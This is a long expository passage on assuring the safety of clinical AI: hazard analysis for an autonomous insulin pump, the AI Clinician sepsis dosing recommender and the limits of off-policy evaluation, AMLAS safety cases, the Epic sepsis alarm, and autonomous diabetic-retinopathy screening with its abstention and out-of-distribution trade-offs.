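The functional resonance analysis method, or FRAM, starts with how people do their everyday work. Its users break the work into functions and describe six aspects of each. For the function "adjust the insulin rate", done by hand, these could be:

- Input: a new glucose result.
- Output: a new insulin rate.
- Preconditions: a working line into the vein and a current prescription.
- Resources: a trained nurse and a supply of insulin.
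- Controls: the written protocol and the pump's limits.
- Time: how soon after the result the nurse must act.

Analysts then ask how each aspect varies on ordinary days and how variation in one function affects others. A glucose result might come a little late because the nurse is helping a colleague, and the feed might stop a little early. Neither would matter much alone, but together they could leave the patient with too much insulin.

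FRAM can also identify ordinary habits that prevent accidents, such as the nurse looking at the patient while checking the pumps. The written procedure for adjusting insulin might not mention this habit, so an analysis based on the procedure would not show that automation removes it. The York team used FRAM for this reason, along with a technique for predicting human error and a risk-modelling method from England's health service.

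McMillan (2026), in *Using Functional Resonance Analysis Methodology to identify potential safety improvements*, used the method to compare written procedures for drug infusions in a veterinary hospital with what staff actually did. *A new approach to identifying safety measures across transfers of care* applied it to people with type 2 diabetes who use insulin and arrive at hospital as emergencies, looking for points where variation could serve as an early warning. For the autonomous insulin pump, a useful warning might be the time between a nurse stopping a feed and the pump receiving that information. A hospital could measure this delay every day without waiting for anyone's glucose to fall dangerously low.

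### How complete is the list of hazards?

There is little evidence about how many hazards these methods miss. Hagiwara and colleagues rate STPA as modelling the interaction between people and software explicitly, and HAZOP as doing so only moderately. These ratings are their judgement of what each method is designed to cover, not a count of the hazards that comparable teams found with each. Their analysis also deliberately excluded data quality and algorithm failures. That is reasonable for a study of how clinicians use software, but a careful STPA can miss an inaccurate sensor if the analysts exclude it from the scope.

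One could estimate the number of missed hazards by having two teams search separately. Suppose the first finds 40 hazards in the autonomous pump and the second finds 30, of which 24 are on both lists. The second team has found 24 of the first team's 40, or 60%. If it found 60% of all hazards, there are 30 / 0.6 = 50 in total. Together the teams have found 46, so about four remain.

Like the Good–Turing estimate for driving encounters, this method uses the hazards people have found to estimate how many they have missed. It assumes that the teams work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find, and both assumptions are unlikely to hold. Two teams of engineers who had never worked in intensive care would tend to find the same obvious hazards and miss the dextrose. Their lists would overlap heavily, so the estimated number of hazards left to find would be close to zero. Including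 a nurse or pharmacist in one of the teams would probably reveal more than adding a third team of engineers.

Developers and regulators in the York interviews generally thought that existing safety practices were a good starting point. One interviewee estimated that about 80% of what manufacturers do for medical devices would apply to artificial intelligence and that the other 20% would need new standards. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues argue in *The Safety of Autonomy* that existing safety processes remain valid for autonomous systems but need additional methods, especially where machine learning handles perception and decisions. For the insulin pump, the existing processes would cover the motor, the battery and much of the software. The additional work would include finding out what information nurses use when they adjust insulin and deciding which of that information the pump needs.

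## Sepsis software: a treatment recommender and a hospital alarm

Doctors broadly agree on the glucose range that insulin pump controllers aim for, but sepsis has no such agreed target. Software that recommends sepsis treatment therefore has to learn from doctors who are unsure what works best. The AI Clinician, a research system from Imperial College London, suggests doses and leaves the decision to a doctor. Habli and colleagues had it in mind when they imagined software recommending more fluid for a patient who visibly had too much already.

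Sepsis can make blood pressure fall dangerously low. Doctors treat this with fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. They have traditionally aimed for a mean arterial pressure (the average over a heartbeat) above 65 millimetres of mercury (mmHg), giving fluid until it stops helping and then starting vasopressors. Habli and colleagues note that a single target now looks inappropriate and that the right balance between fluids and vasopressors is still disputed. More than 40% of patients with septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis, die in hospital.

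### How the AI Clinician learned its doses

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), used reinforcement learning, a method in which a program works out which actions lead to the best result in the long run. Such programs usually learn by trial and error. This one could not experiment on patients, so it learned from what doctors had done in 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston hospital. The researchers divided up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour blocks and described each block with 48 variables, such as vital signs and laboratory results. They then defined three things:

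- States. A clustering algorithm sorted the blocks into 750 groups of similar patients.
- Actions. There were five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor, including none, which gives 25 combinations.
- Reward. The program got +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if the patient had died, with nothing in between.

The program counted how often each action in each state led to each possible next state. From these counts, it calculated the value of taking action a in state s:

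Q(s, a) = sum over next states s′ of T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + 0.99 × V(s′)]

Here T is the probability of moving to state s′, R is any reward on arriving there, and V is the value of the best action available from there. The 0.99 makes later rewards count slightly less. If an action led straight to survival for 80% of patients and to death for the other 20%, its value would be 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60. In every state, the AI Clinician recommends the action with the highest value.

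Komorowski and colleagues then tested the software on the records of 79,073 admissions to 128 other American intensive care units. On average, it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors had given. It recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, whereas doctors had given them 17% of the time.

### Why rewarding survival does not rule out dangerous doses

The reward depends only on whether the patient lived, so a dangerous dose gets credit whenever the patient survives it. This would average out over enough patients, but doctors avoid dangerous doses, so the records contain few of them.

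Suppose that 1,000 very ill patients in one state received strong treatment and 400 of them died, which gives strong treatment a value of 20. Eight other patients in the same state received almost no treatment and one died, which gives a value of 75, so the algorithm recommends almost no treatment. Even if almost no treatment carried the same 40% risk of death, the chance of at most one death among eight patients would be 11%. An algorithm that picks the best of up to 25 actions in each of 750 states will pick many such lucky results. The eight patients may also have been less ill than their records suggested.

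*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) describes learned sepsis treatment policies that tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) cites a similar criticism from 2019 that the usual treatments for severely ill patients have consistently low rewards, while rarer treatments can have high but unreliable reward estimates.

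To guard against this, the AI Clinician's developers left out any transition between states that they had seen fewer than five times. To reassure critics, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) reported in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237 states, nearly a third of the total, the software recommended something that doctors did at most 5% of the time.

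Considering each block separately can also lead to dangerous jumps in dose. *ICU-Sepsis* (2024), which describes a simplified sepsis model for testing algorithms, explains that vasopressor doses should change gradually because abrupt changes can cause high blood pressure or a disturbed heart rhythm. If a program bases its recommendations only on the patient's current state, nothing discourages abrupt changes. A small change in condition that moves the patient from one state to another could raise the recommended dose from low to maximum within four hours.

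### Turning four hazards into tests

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, looked directly for dangerous recommendations. The team included safety engineers from the University of York and three of the AI Clinician's developers. Expert clinicians helped them choose four hazards, which covered giving too little and too much of each treatment. To count how often each hazard occurred, the team had to define it using measurements in the records.

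| Hazard | Patient's condition | Unsafe dose | How often doctors gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated low blood pressure | Mean arterial pressure below 55 mmHg | No vasopressor, and no more than 20 mL of fluid an hour | 15,630 of 29,089 times (54%) |
| Blood pressure driven too high | Mean arterial pressure above 95 | Maximum vasopressor (over 0.65 micrograms per kg a minute) | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
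| Low pressure with too little fluid in the circulation | Mean arterial pressure 55 or lower, central venous pressure 5 or lower | No fluid | 356 of 661 (54%) |
| Fluid overload | Mean arterial pressure 75 or higher, central venous pressure 15 or higher, over 10 litres of fluid accumulated | Maximum fluid (over 240 mL an hour) | 3,517 of 9,409 (37%) |

Central venous pressure is the pressure in the large veins near the heart. Festor and colleagues call it a poor guide to how much fluid a patient needs, but the records contained no better measure. Doctors also disagree about what counts as low blood pressure, so the team repeated the comparison with a range of thresholds.

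For three of the four hazards, the AI Clinician recommended unsafe doses less often than doctors had given them. For the fourth, low pressure with too little fluid, the difference was not statistically significant. Across all four hazards, doctors made 21,489 unsafe decisions at 984,269 decision points (2.2%), and the AI Clinician would have made 20,079.

The team then changed the reward to subtract 30 points, a penalty they chose by trial and error, whenever a decision met one of the four definitions. For example, an unsafe action that had been worth 60 would now be worth 30, so a safer action worth 40 would replace it. After retraining, the number of unsafe recommendations fell to 18,929 (1.9%), 12% fewer than the doctors' total. The new version recommended low doses of vasopressor more often, possibly because this corrected some of the untreated low blood pressure.

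This modest improvement still leaves almost 19,000 recommendations that the team had defined as unsafe. A penalty only discourages such doses. A separate rule that checked every recommendation could block them all, but it would sometimes block the right treatment. For example, doctors may deliberately raise blood pressure in a patient with a certain kind of brain haemorrhage.

The team also tested the retrained software on the same four hazards it had been penalised for, which shows little about any others. None of the four definitions compares one dose with the next, so they could not detect a dangerous jump. In her York doctoral thesis, *Embracing Machine Learning in Safety Assurance in Healthcare*, Jia (2021) treated a sharp change in dose as a separate hazard. For each patient, she compared the largest single change in vasopressor dose under the doctors with the largest under a learned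 policy, then repeated the comparison after modifying the policy. Burden, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-driven design of machine learning for sepsis treatment*, explain that this work began with a model of the clinical workflow around the software. That probably matters, because anyone who pictures a nurse changing the pump every few hours will soon think about the size of each change.

The comparison with doctors is hard to interpret. By the study's definition, doctors left dangerously low blood pressure untreated more than half the time, and they were probably not wrong every time. Festor and colleagues found that these decisions were more common among patients who were otherwise less ill, and suggest that doctors may have chosen to tolerate the low pressure. The data also still included some patients near the end of life, whom the team had tried to exclude. The software's lower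 count therefore shows that it followed the four rules more often, which may or may not have been better for the patients. The statistical test treated every decision as independent, although many came from the same patient, so it probably overstated the certainty of the differences.

### What old records cannot show

To find out whether the AI Clinician's doses are better, researchers would need to know what happened to patients who received them. But in the 128 intensive care units, patients received close to the recommended fluid dose only about 36% of the time, and close to the recommended vasopressor dose about 58% of the time.

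Researchers try to get around this with off-policy evaluation, which estimates the results of one policy from records of another. Komorowski and colleagues gave each patient's outcome a weight:

weight = product over all blocks of (probability of the dose under the AI's policy / probability of the dose under the doctors' policy)

Patients who happened to receive the recommended doses count heavily and the others count very little, so the result may depend on very few patients. Suppose doctors chose the recommended action half the time. The average record in the Boston data has about 14 blocks, so if the choices were independent, one patient in 2^14, or 16,384, would match the AI throughout, which is about five of the 79,073. More would match in reality, because choices for the same patient are related, but they would tend to be stable patients whose treatment is easy to predict.

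By this method, the AI Clinician scored 84.5 and the doctors 56.9, on a scale from −100 (everyone dies) to +100 (everyone survives). If we ignore the discount for later rewards, these scores correspond to survival of about 92% and 78%. Adjusting two familiar treatments would then cut deaths by nearly two-thirds, which is very hard to believe when, as Komorowski and colleagues say, every attempt over the previous 10 to 15 years to reduce sepsis deaths with new treatments had failed. In the later safety study, the original AI Clinician scored 99.5, the retrained version 90 and the doctors 0. Such scores can't be used to predict survival, because on the 2018 scale they would mean that almost nobody would die under the original software and half the patients would die under the doctors, although only 19% of the Boston patients died within 90 days.

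A policy can score well by always withholding treatment. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) points out that doctors rarely withhold treatment from critically ill patients, so a program that always withheld it would match the care given to almost none of the patients who died. Their deaths would therefore hardly count against the program. Jeter and colleagues made this criticism of the AI Clinician in 2019, after finding that a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors.

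Komorowski and colleagues replied that the no-drug score comes only from the healthiest patients, the ones who received no drugs. They argued that the AI Clinician could not benefit from the same bias because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors give. They also objected that Jeter and colleagues had used a different model and only 5,366 patients. Their reply is a fairly good answer to the charge that the software undertreats people. But they also conceded that the scoring method can rank an absurd policy above real doctors, which is a good reason not to trust the score of a sensible-looking one. They described the software as "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

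Komorowski and colleagues also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the recommendations. This is also weak evidence. Doctors tend to give unusual doses to patients with unusual problems, so almost any policy that recommended typical doses would appear to save lives.

Missing information makes all these comparisons less reliable. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) explains that doctors who have information about a patient that the software lacks can get better results even when their policy scores lower. For example, a doctor who sees that a patient has too much fluid in their body will give less, but the record shows only that the patient received a small dose and survived. Sometimes the software had more information, because the AI Clinician received some laboratory results before the doctors could have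 seen them.

Later research has studied how clinicians respond to the recommendations. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) presents an interactive tool for exploring the AI Clinician's suggestions, and notes criticism that they often depart from bedside doctors' best understanding. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes an experiment using 24 patient scenarios, some chosen because the AI's doses agreed with what doctors had done. Experiments like this can test whether doctors would notice a bad recommendation, which is a necessary part of the case for safety, but they can't show whether patients would live longer because no real patients are treated.

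### AMLAS

Festor and colleagues organised their study using AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method that researchers at York developed for building a safety case for a machine-learning component. *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (Laher, Brackstone and colleagues, 2022) describes the method's six stages. Each stage has a template for the argument that the developer must make.

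| Stage | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The developers know how the component could contribute to hazards in the wider clinical system |
| 2. Requirements | The safety requirements for the component are enough to control that contribution |
| 3. Data management | The data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough to meet those requirements |
| 4. Model learning | The developers have built a model that meets the requirements |
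| 5. Verification | The model also meets them on data that the development team has not seen |
| 6. Deployment | The model still meets them inside the hospital's systems and working routines |

Developers repeat stages when they find problems, as Festor and colleagues did when they changed the reward. Before the first stage, someone must have analysed the hazards of the whole system, using a method such as HAZOP or STPA. AMLAS cannot make up for a poor hazard analysis. If the analysis misses the danger of sudden dose changes, the requirements won't rule them out, and a model could pass all six stages while still recommending one.

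### A safety case for the sepsis recommender

A safety case for the retrained AI Clinician would need a main claim that specifies the clinical setting. The claim might be that using the software to advise intensive care doctors on fluid and vasopressor doses for adults with sepsis does not make death or serious injury more likely than under current practice. The evidence described so far would support that claim as follows.

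| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Developers have found the important hazards | Four hazards chosen by clinicians, and Jia's work on sudden changes in dose | Other hazards, such as giving fluid to someone with heart failure, are covered elsewhere |
| The definitions identify real danger | Published research, and tests with several thresholds | An untreated low pressure is usually a mistake and not a choice |
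| The training data represent future patients | 17,083 admissions in Boston between 2001 and 2012 | Patients, equipment and treatment are still similar |
| The software recommends unsafe doses less often than doctors give them | 1.9% of decisions against 2.2% | Fewer unsafe doses by these definitions means less harm |
| Following the recommendations would not reduce survival (weakest link) | A higher score in off-policy evaluation | The records include everything that affected both the doctor's choice and the outcome |
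| Doctors would reject bad recommendations | Experiments with scenarios could provide some | Doctors have the time and information to judge each dose |

The claim about survival is the weakest because it depends on the records containing all the information doctors use, and they are known not to. More records of the same kind would have the same gap. The claim that doctors will reject bad advice also needs much more evidence, but researchers can collect it in a simulated intensive care unit without putting anyone at risk. Only a trial with patients could properly support the survival claim, and an ethics committee would want reasonable evidence of safety before allowing one. A sensible first step would be to restrict the software to small changes from what the doctor intends to give, so that a wrong recommendation would do less damage.

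### What the appraisal and the NHS guidance added

Laher and colleagues held three one-hour workshops with each of two health software manufacturers, asking how AMLAS compared with their own practice. One company made software that helps to read mammograms, and the other made software that identifies people at high risk of needing emergency care. The appraisal was not independent, since its authors included staff from two health technology companies and Habli, whose university developed AMLAS. The sample of two manufacturers was also very small.

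Both manufacturers said they could follow the method, but both judged safety mainly by how accurate their models were. Neither explicitly derived the model's requirements from hazards in the wider clinical system. For instance, the second company required a false-negative rate of zero for extreme events such as deaths, which no finite test could demonstrate.

*Moving beyond the AI sales pitch* (Habli, Sujan and Lawton, 2024) describes this as confusing performance with safety. As with the oximeters, a good overall figure can hide poor results for some groups, such as patients with several illnesses.

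The appraisal found several gaps in AMLAS itself:

- It mentions experts but does not specify where developers should involve clinicians.
- It is unclear which of the four qualities required of data would cover a change in the patients over time.
- It does not explicitly require a check for unfair results in particular groups of patients.
- It has no stages after deployment, and so too little on monitoring the software and controlling later changes to it.
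- It does not explicitly give the hospital a part in deployment, although hospital staff know how the work is really done.

NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*, last edited in February 2023, is meant to fill these gaps. It lists six points at which clinicians should contribute, from describing the clinical pathway to testing the software in practice. It tells manufacturers to set a safety requirement for data drift (differences between the training data and the data in live use) and to look for bias even in data from the hospital where they will deploy the software. The manufacturer and hospital must also agree who will monitor the model and who will manage any changes.

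Under the requirement on drift, the AI Clinician's developers would have to show that treatment had not changed too much since 2012, when its training records end. However, NHS Digital does not say how much drift is acceptable or how often anyone should check for it. It also asks manufacturers to identify the "full range of hazards", but none of the six techniques it suggests can guarantee that they will. The guidance is still useful because a hospital can take the list of responsibilities in it to a supplier and ask the supplier to name who will take on each one.

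### An alarm that missed two patients in three

A much more widely used kind of sepsis software raises an alarm but does not choose or give treatment, so it has far less autonomy than an insulin pump. One example, the Epic Sepsis Model from the American electronic records company Epic, estimates from a patient's record whether they have or are developing sepsis and alerts staff. The model can still contribute to harm if staff wait for an alarm that never comes, or if they get so many false alarms that they stop responding.

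In 2021, Wong and colleagues published an external validation of the model, a test by researchers other than its developer on patients whose data were not used to build it. According to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a review, the model identified 33% of the patients with sepsis (its sensitivity), and 12% of its alarms were correct (its positive predictive value). At these rates, for every 100 patients with sepsis, the model would miss 67 and raise 33 / 0.12 = 275 alarms, of which 242 would be false.

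A hospital could lower the alarm's threshold to catch more cases, but that would add false alarms to a system that already produces seven for every correct one. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more cases. Adjusting the threshold for a particular ward can give a better balance there, but it can't make the model better at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it.

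Other sepsis alarms have done better. The same review describes a study of the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System that covered more than 590,000 patient encounters. In-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not. The comparison was not randomised, and wards that respond quickly may also give better care in other ways. But the study measured patient outcomes, which accuracy figures do not. Habli and colleagues note that existing alarms for deteriorating patients already identify many of them without always leading to more treatment. A more accurate alarm would not help much on a ward where nobody is free to respond.

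### When the same software meets different patients

Distribution shift can make an alarm less useful at a new hospital even if nobody changes the software. The simplest shift is in how common the illness is. Suppose that 70 of every 1,000 patients at one hospital have sepsis, and an alarm performs there as the Epic model did. It identifies 23 of the 70 and raises 169 false alarms among the other 930, a false alarm rate of about 18%. At a second hospital, only 20 of every 1,000 patients have sepsis. With the same sensitivity and false alarm rate, the alarm identifies about 7 of them and raises 178 false alarms. The share of alarms that are correct falls from 12% to about 4%.

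Hospitals also record the same things differently. While preparing data from other hospitals to test the AI Clinician, Komorowski and colleagues found more than 10,000 free-text labels for prescriptions of one vasopressor, norepinephrine. Software that recognised only some of these labels would miss many patients who were receiving the drug. The team also had to exclude 331 of the 459 intensive care units because their records of fluids and vasopressors were too incomplete. This was reasonable for research, but it means the results apply only to units that keep good records. A hospital wanting to use the software would first need to show that its own records were good enough.

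A third kind of shift is a change in medical practice. If one hospital orders a blood test for nearly everyone and another orders it only when a doctor suspects sepsis, the presence of a result indicates suspected sepsis only at the second. A model trained there could learn to treat the test as a warning sign, and would then raise false alarms at the first. The Epic model's poor results do not by themselves show which of these shifts was responsible, or whether any was, because a model can also perform badly at a new hospital if it was never very accurate.

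Hospitals therefore need to test an alarm on their own patients, whatever the results elsewhere. The mammogram company in the AMLAS appraisal did something similar when it ran its model at each new site and recalibrated it if necessary. A hospital can run a sepsis alarm for a few months without showing the alerts to staff, then compare the alerts with the patients who turned out to have sepsis. About 100 patients with sepsis would be enough to estimate a sensitivity near 33% to within 9 percentage points. If 70 patients in 1,000 have sepsis, that takes around 1,400 admissions. Measuring sensitivity in smaller groups of patients would take longer, and the hospital would have to repeat the test after a major change to the software or to the way staff keep records.

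Running the AI Clinician silently would reveal much less. It could show how often the software recommends an obviously dangerous dose and how often it disagrees with the doctors. But patients would still receive the doctors' doses, so the hospital could not tell whether the software or the doctors were right.

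## Eye photographs and chest X-rays read without a clinician

Researchers can check how well software reads a medical image by giving the same patient a better examination on the same day, whereas they have no reference answer for the right dose for a patient with sepsis. In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which checks retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a specialist seeing them. It was the first autonomous AI diagnostic system the agency had authorised in any field of medicine. Its maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, has since renamed it LumineticsCore.

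Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the small blood vessels of the retina. More than 24,000 Americans lose vision to it each year, according to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as doctors recommend. With IDx-DR, a family doctor's staff can do the test during an ordinary visit. Many patients would probably not be examined otherwise.

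### The trial in ten primary care offices

Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at 10 American primary care offices. Staff who had never photographed an eye got four hours of training and then took two pictures of each eye. The software checked that the pictures were clear enough, then reported whether the patient had more than mild retinopathy or macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. Certified photographers also took wider, stereoscopic pictures of the same eyes. Three expert readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded these without seeing the software's results.

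| Measure | Patients | Estimate (95% interval) | Preset target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease detected (sensitivity) | 173 of 198 | 87.2% (81.8% to 91.2%) | 85% |
| Healthy patients cleared (specificity) | 556 of 621 | 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%) | 82.5% |
| Pictures clear enough to read | 819 of 852 | 96.1% (94.6% to 97.3%) | No figure given |

The first two estimates come from a statistical model, so they differ slightly from the raw counts. Midway through the study, the researchers recruited extra people with poorly controlled glucose to get enough cases of disease, and they corrected the specificity estimate for this.

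The trial supports the specificity target better than the sensitivity target. The whole interval for specificity lies above the 82.5% target, but the interval for sensitivity extends down to about 82%, so true sensitivity could be below the 85% target. The formal test only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75%, which it did comfortably.

The software missed 25 of the 198 patients with disease, so it detected 87%. Ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly did worse in three earlier studies that Abràmoff and colleagues cite, detecting 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same grading scale. The software also detected all 16 patients with proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced stage. But by the formula for a run without failures, 16 detections out of 16 are compatible with a miss rate of up to 17%.

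An almost identical version had scored 97% in the laboratory. The score likely dropped in part because the laboratory's expert readers had graded the same pictures as the software, so disease outside the frame could not count as a miss. The Wisconsin readers had pictures covering more than twice as much of the retina. IDx paid for the trial, and Abràmoff has led the company, but an outside firm held the locked software and the results until the data were final. The outside firm's role and the demanding comparison make this unusually good evidence from a company testing its own product.

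### What the evidence covers

The FDA authorised IDx-DR for adults aged 22 or older who have diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. The trial defines the operating domain more narrowly, because its participants had no persistent vision loss, blurred vision or floaters and had never had laser treatment or surgery on the retina. A busy office might well want to photograph a patient who mentions blurred vision at a check-up, but the trial provides no evidence about such patients.

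The camera is also part of the domain. All ten offices used the same tabletop model. The company later paired the software with a cheaper handheld camera that takes one picture per eye, with less contrast and less of the retina in view. The old results could not be assumed to apply to the new camera, because no algorithm can detect a lesion outside the picture. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* reports that the company ran a new prospective study of the combination at eight sites in 2023.

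The last limit is the range of diseases the software was designed to detect. Among the 819 patients, 11 had an enlarged optic cup, which can be a sign of glaucoma, and 26 had deposits or pigment loss as seen in macular degeneration. The software did not flag 6 of the first group and 13 of the second. These are not errors under the intended use, and Abràmoff and colleagues stress that they did not design the trial to measure other eye diseases. However, a patient who is told that the test found nothing may reasonably conclude that their eyes are healthy and skip the examination that would have found glaucoma. If so, the insufficiency is in the specification of the service, which includes what staff tell the patient.

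### Google's system in Thai clinics

Thailand has around 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retina specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures away to be read, which could take up to 10 weeks. Google's software could give a result in under 10 minutes and was more than 90% accurate in the laboratory. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, watched nurses use it in 11 Thai clinics and interviewed them.

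The software rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 article in MIT Technology Review. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the pictures came out blurred or with dark areas. The study's protocol sent patients with rejected pictures to a specialist at another clinic on another day. Some nurses lost time retaking or editing rejected pictures that they thought plainly showed healthy eyes. The software also needed to upload each picture. One nurse said her clinic had screened only 10 patients in two hours because of the slow connection, although people had been waiting since six in the morning.

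No part of the system had malfunctioned. The poor light was a triggering condition, and the model's inability to read dim pictures was a performance insufficiency. The rule that sent every patient whose picture was rejected to a specialist was part of the specification, and the team could change it quickly. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) explains that eye specialists began to review the unreadable pictures alongside the patients' records to decide whether each patient needed to make the journey.

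An accuracy test would not have revealed this problem. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, tested the system on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. The system detected 91.4% of cases of sight-threatening disease, while specialists who checked the same pictures detected 84.8%, with almost identical specificity. Yet 31.5% of patients needed a referral, for disease, unreadable pictures or poor eyesight. The good accuracy and the nurses' complaints are both believable because they concern different things.

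IDx-DR's 4% and the Thai fifth are not directly comparable, because the first counts patients and the second counts images. The American staff also had more time per patient than a nurse with a queue can give everyone. They could make up to three attempts at a photograph, then give eye drops to widen the pupils, wait up to half an hour and make three more. Nearly a quarter of patients needed the drops.

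The share of unreadable images varies widely at other clinics. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 review, found that between 3% and 24% of images were unreadable across several deployments. In one study it covers, the software rejected 36% of images and an ophthalmologist rejected only 16%. *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* reports that human readers also differ from one another, with rejection rates from 3% to 27% in one American programme.

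### What abstention does to 1,000 patients

IDx-DR's 87% sensitivity in the trial excludes the 33 patients whose pictures the software could not read, ten of whom had disease. Sensitivity falls to 83% if those ten are counted as missed, and rises to 88% if they are counted as detected because they would go to a specialist. The right figure depends on whether they see the specialist.

Suppose a clinic photographs 1,000 patients, of whom 200 have retinopathy. Of the 1,000, 200 have poor pictures, and 60 of these patients have the disease, the same 30% as in the trial's unreadable group. On clear pictures, the software detects the disease in 90% of patients who have it and clears 90% of those who don't. On poor pictures, it would detect 70% and clear 80%. The developer can let the software read every picture or make it reject the poor ones. Suppose also that 60% of patients see a specialist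 after being told they have the disease, but only 30% do after being told their pictures couldn't be read.

| Result | Reads every picture | Rejects the poor ones |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with disease wrongly cleared | 32 | 14 |
| Patients with disease who get no answer | 0 | 60 |
| Sensitivity among patients who get an answer | 84% | 90% |
| Patients referred | 262 | 392 |
| Healthy patients among them | 94 | 206 |
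| Patients with disease who reach a specialist | 101 | 94 |

Abstention more than halves the wrong answers and improves the published sensitivity, but fewer patients with the disease reach a specialist. It also sends 130 more people to specialists, which would lengthen the wait for everyone in a country with few specialists.

The comparison turns on the patients with poor pictures. If the software's sensitivity on those pictures is s, and a share a of patients attend after a positive result, reading the pictures gets s × a of those with disease to a specialist. Rejecting them gets b there, where b is the share who attend after a failed picture. Rejection therefore helps more patients reach care only if

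b > s × a

In this example, s × a is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and b is 0.3. A phone call, a free bus ticket or a same-day specialist could raise b above 0.42 without changing the software. Even when b is below 0.42, there is a case for rejection, because a patient without an answer at least knows that they have not been cleared.

Attendance after a referral is often low. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a review of eye screening, describes a trial in Rwanda in which 51.5% of patients attended after an immediate result from software, compared with 39.6% after a delayed result from human graders. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* describes an American trial of young people with diabetes in which 64% of those with an abnormal result from autonomous software then saw an eye-care provider, compared with 22% in the control group. Both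 results are good reasons to give an answer on the spot. Neither trial's figures cover patients whose pictures failed, so the 30% in the example is a guess.

Abstention can affect some groups more than others. In the IDx-DR trial, cataract or another clouding of the lens was much more common among the 73 people whose results the researchers could not fully analyse than among the other participants. Black participants made up 47% of those 73 people and 28% of the others. Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference by race, but a simple test on these shares suggests that chance would produce such a gap in only about 1 in 1,000 trials. The software's quality check may not be the cause, since 40 of the 73 had a result from the software but no expert grading. The share of unreadable pictures in each group would still be worth publishing, just as regulators now want pulse oximeter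 errors reported by group.

### Unfamiliar images that look ordinary

A quality check finds pictures that are blurred, dark or badly framed, but it will pass a sharp picture of a disease that was missing from the training data. Out-of-distribution detection is meant to recognise such inputs so that the software can abstain from reading them too.

The simplest method uses the software's own confidence. A typical neural network gives each possible answer a score and converts the scores into probabilities:

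probability of "healthy" = e^(healthy score) / (e^(healthy score) + e^(disease score))

Suppose an eye with a rare tumour scores 6 for "healthy" and 1 for "retinopathy", because it has none of the bleeding or leaking vessels that raise the retinopathy score. The formula gives a 99.3% probability of "healthy". The two probabilities must add up to 100%, so the output cannot show that neither answer fits. A rule that hands over every case below 95% confidence would not hand this one over. *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* (Macrae, 2024) reports interviews with 35 people who build, use or regulate such software in England. One of them, a technology developer, made the same objection, saying that networks "can be highly confident and wrong".

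Another method uses the network's learned features to measure how far an image lies from the training images. This works well for large differences, such as a photograph of the wrong part of the body. It can fail when the abnormality is small, because nearly all of the image is ordinary. It can also fail because the network is trained to separate the known diseases, so its features may leave out the detail needed to detect a new one.

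Even a good detector produces many false alarms when unfamiliar cases are rare. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 pictures show something unfamiliar, and that the detector catches 90% of these and wrongly rejects 5% of the rest. It would hand staff 9 unfamiliar pictures and about 500 ordinary ones. Staff would find something new in fewer than 2% of them, and would probably press for a setting that rejects fewer pictures. Developers also have to tune and test the detector on unfamiliar cases they have thought to collect, so a good test result is weak evidence that it will catch others.

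### Screening results from 2025 and 2026

Products for the same task perform very differently. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, an Indian study from 2025, tested several algorithms and found sensitivities from 60% to 98% and specificities from 14% to 96%. The algorithm with the best overall accuracy, 88%, detected only 68% of cases. Accuracy counts every correct answer equally, so an algorithm can score well in a mostly healthy population by clearing people, even if it misses many who have the disease.

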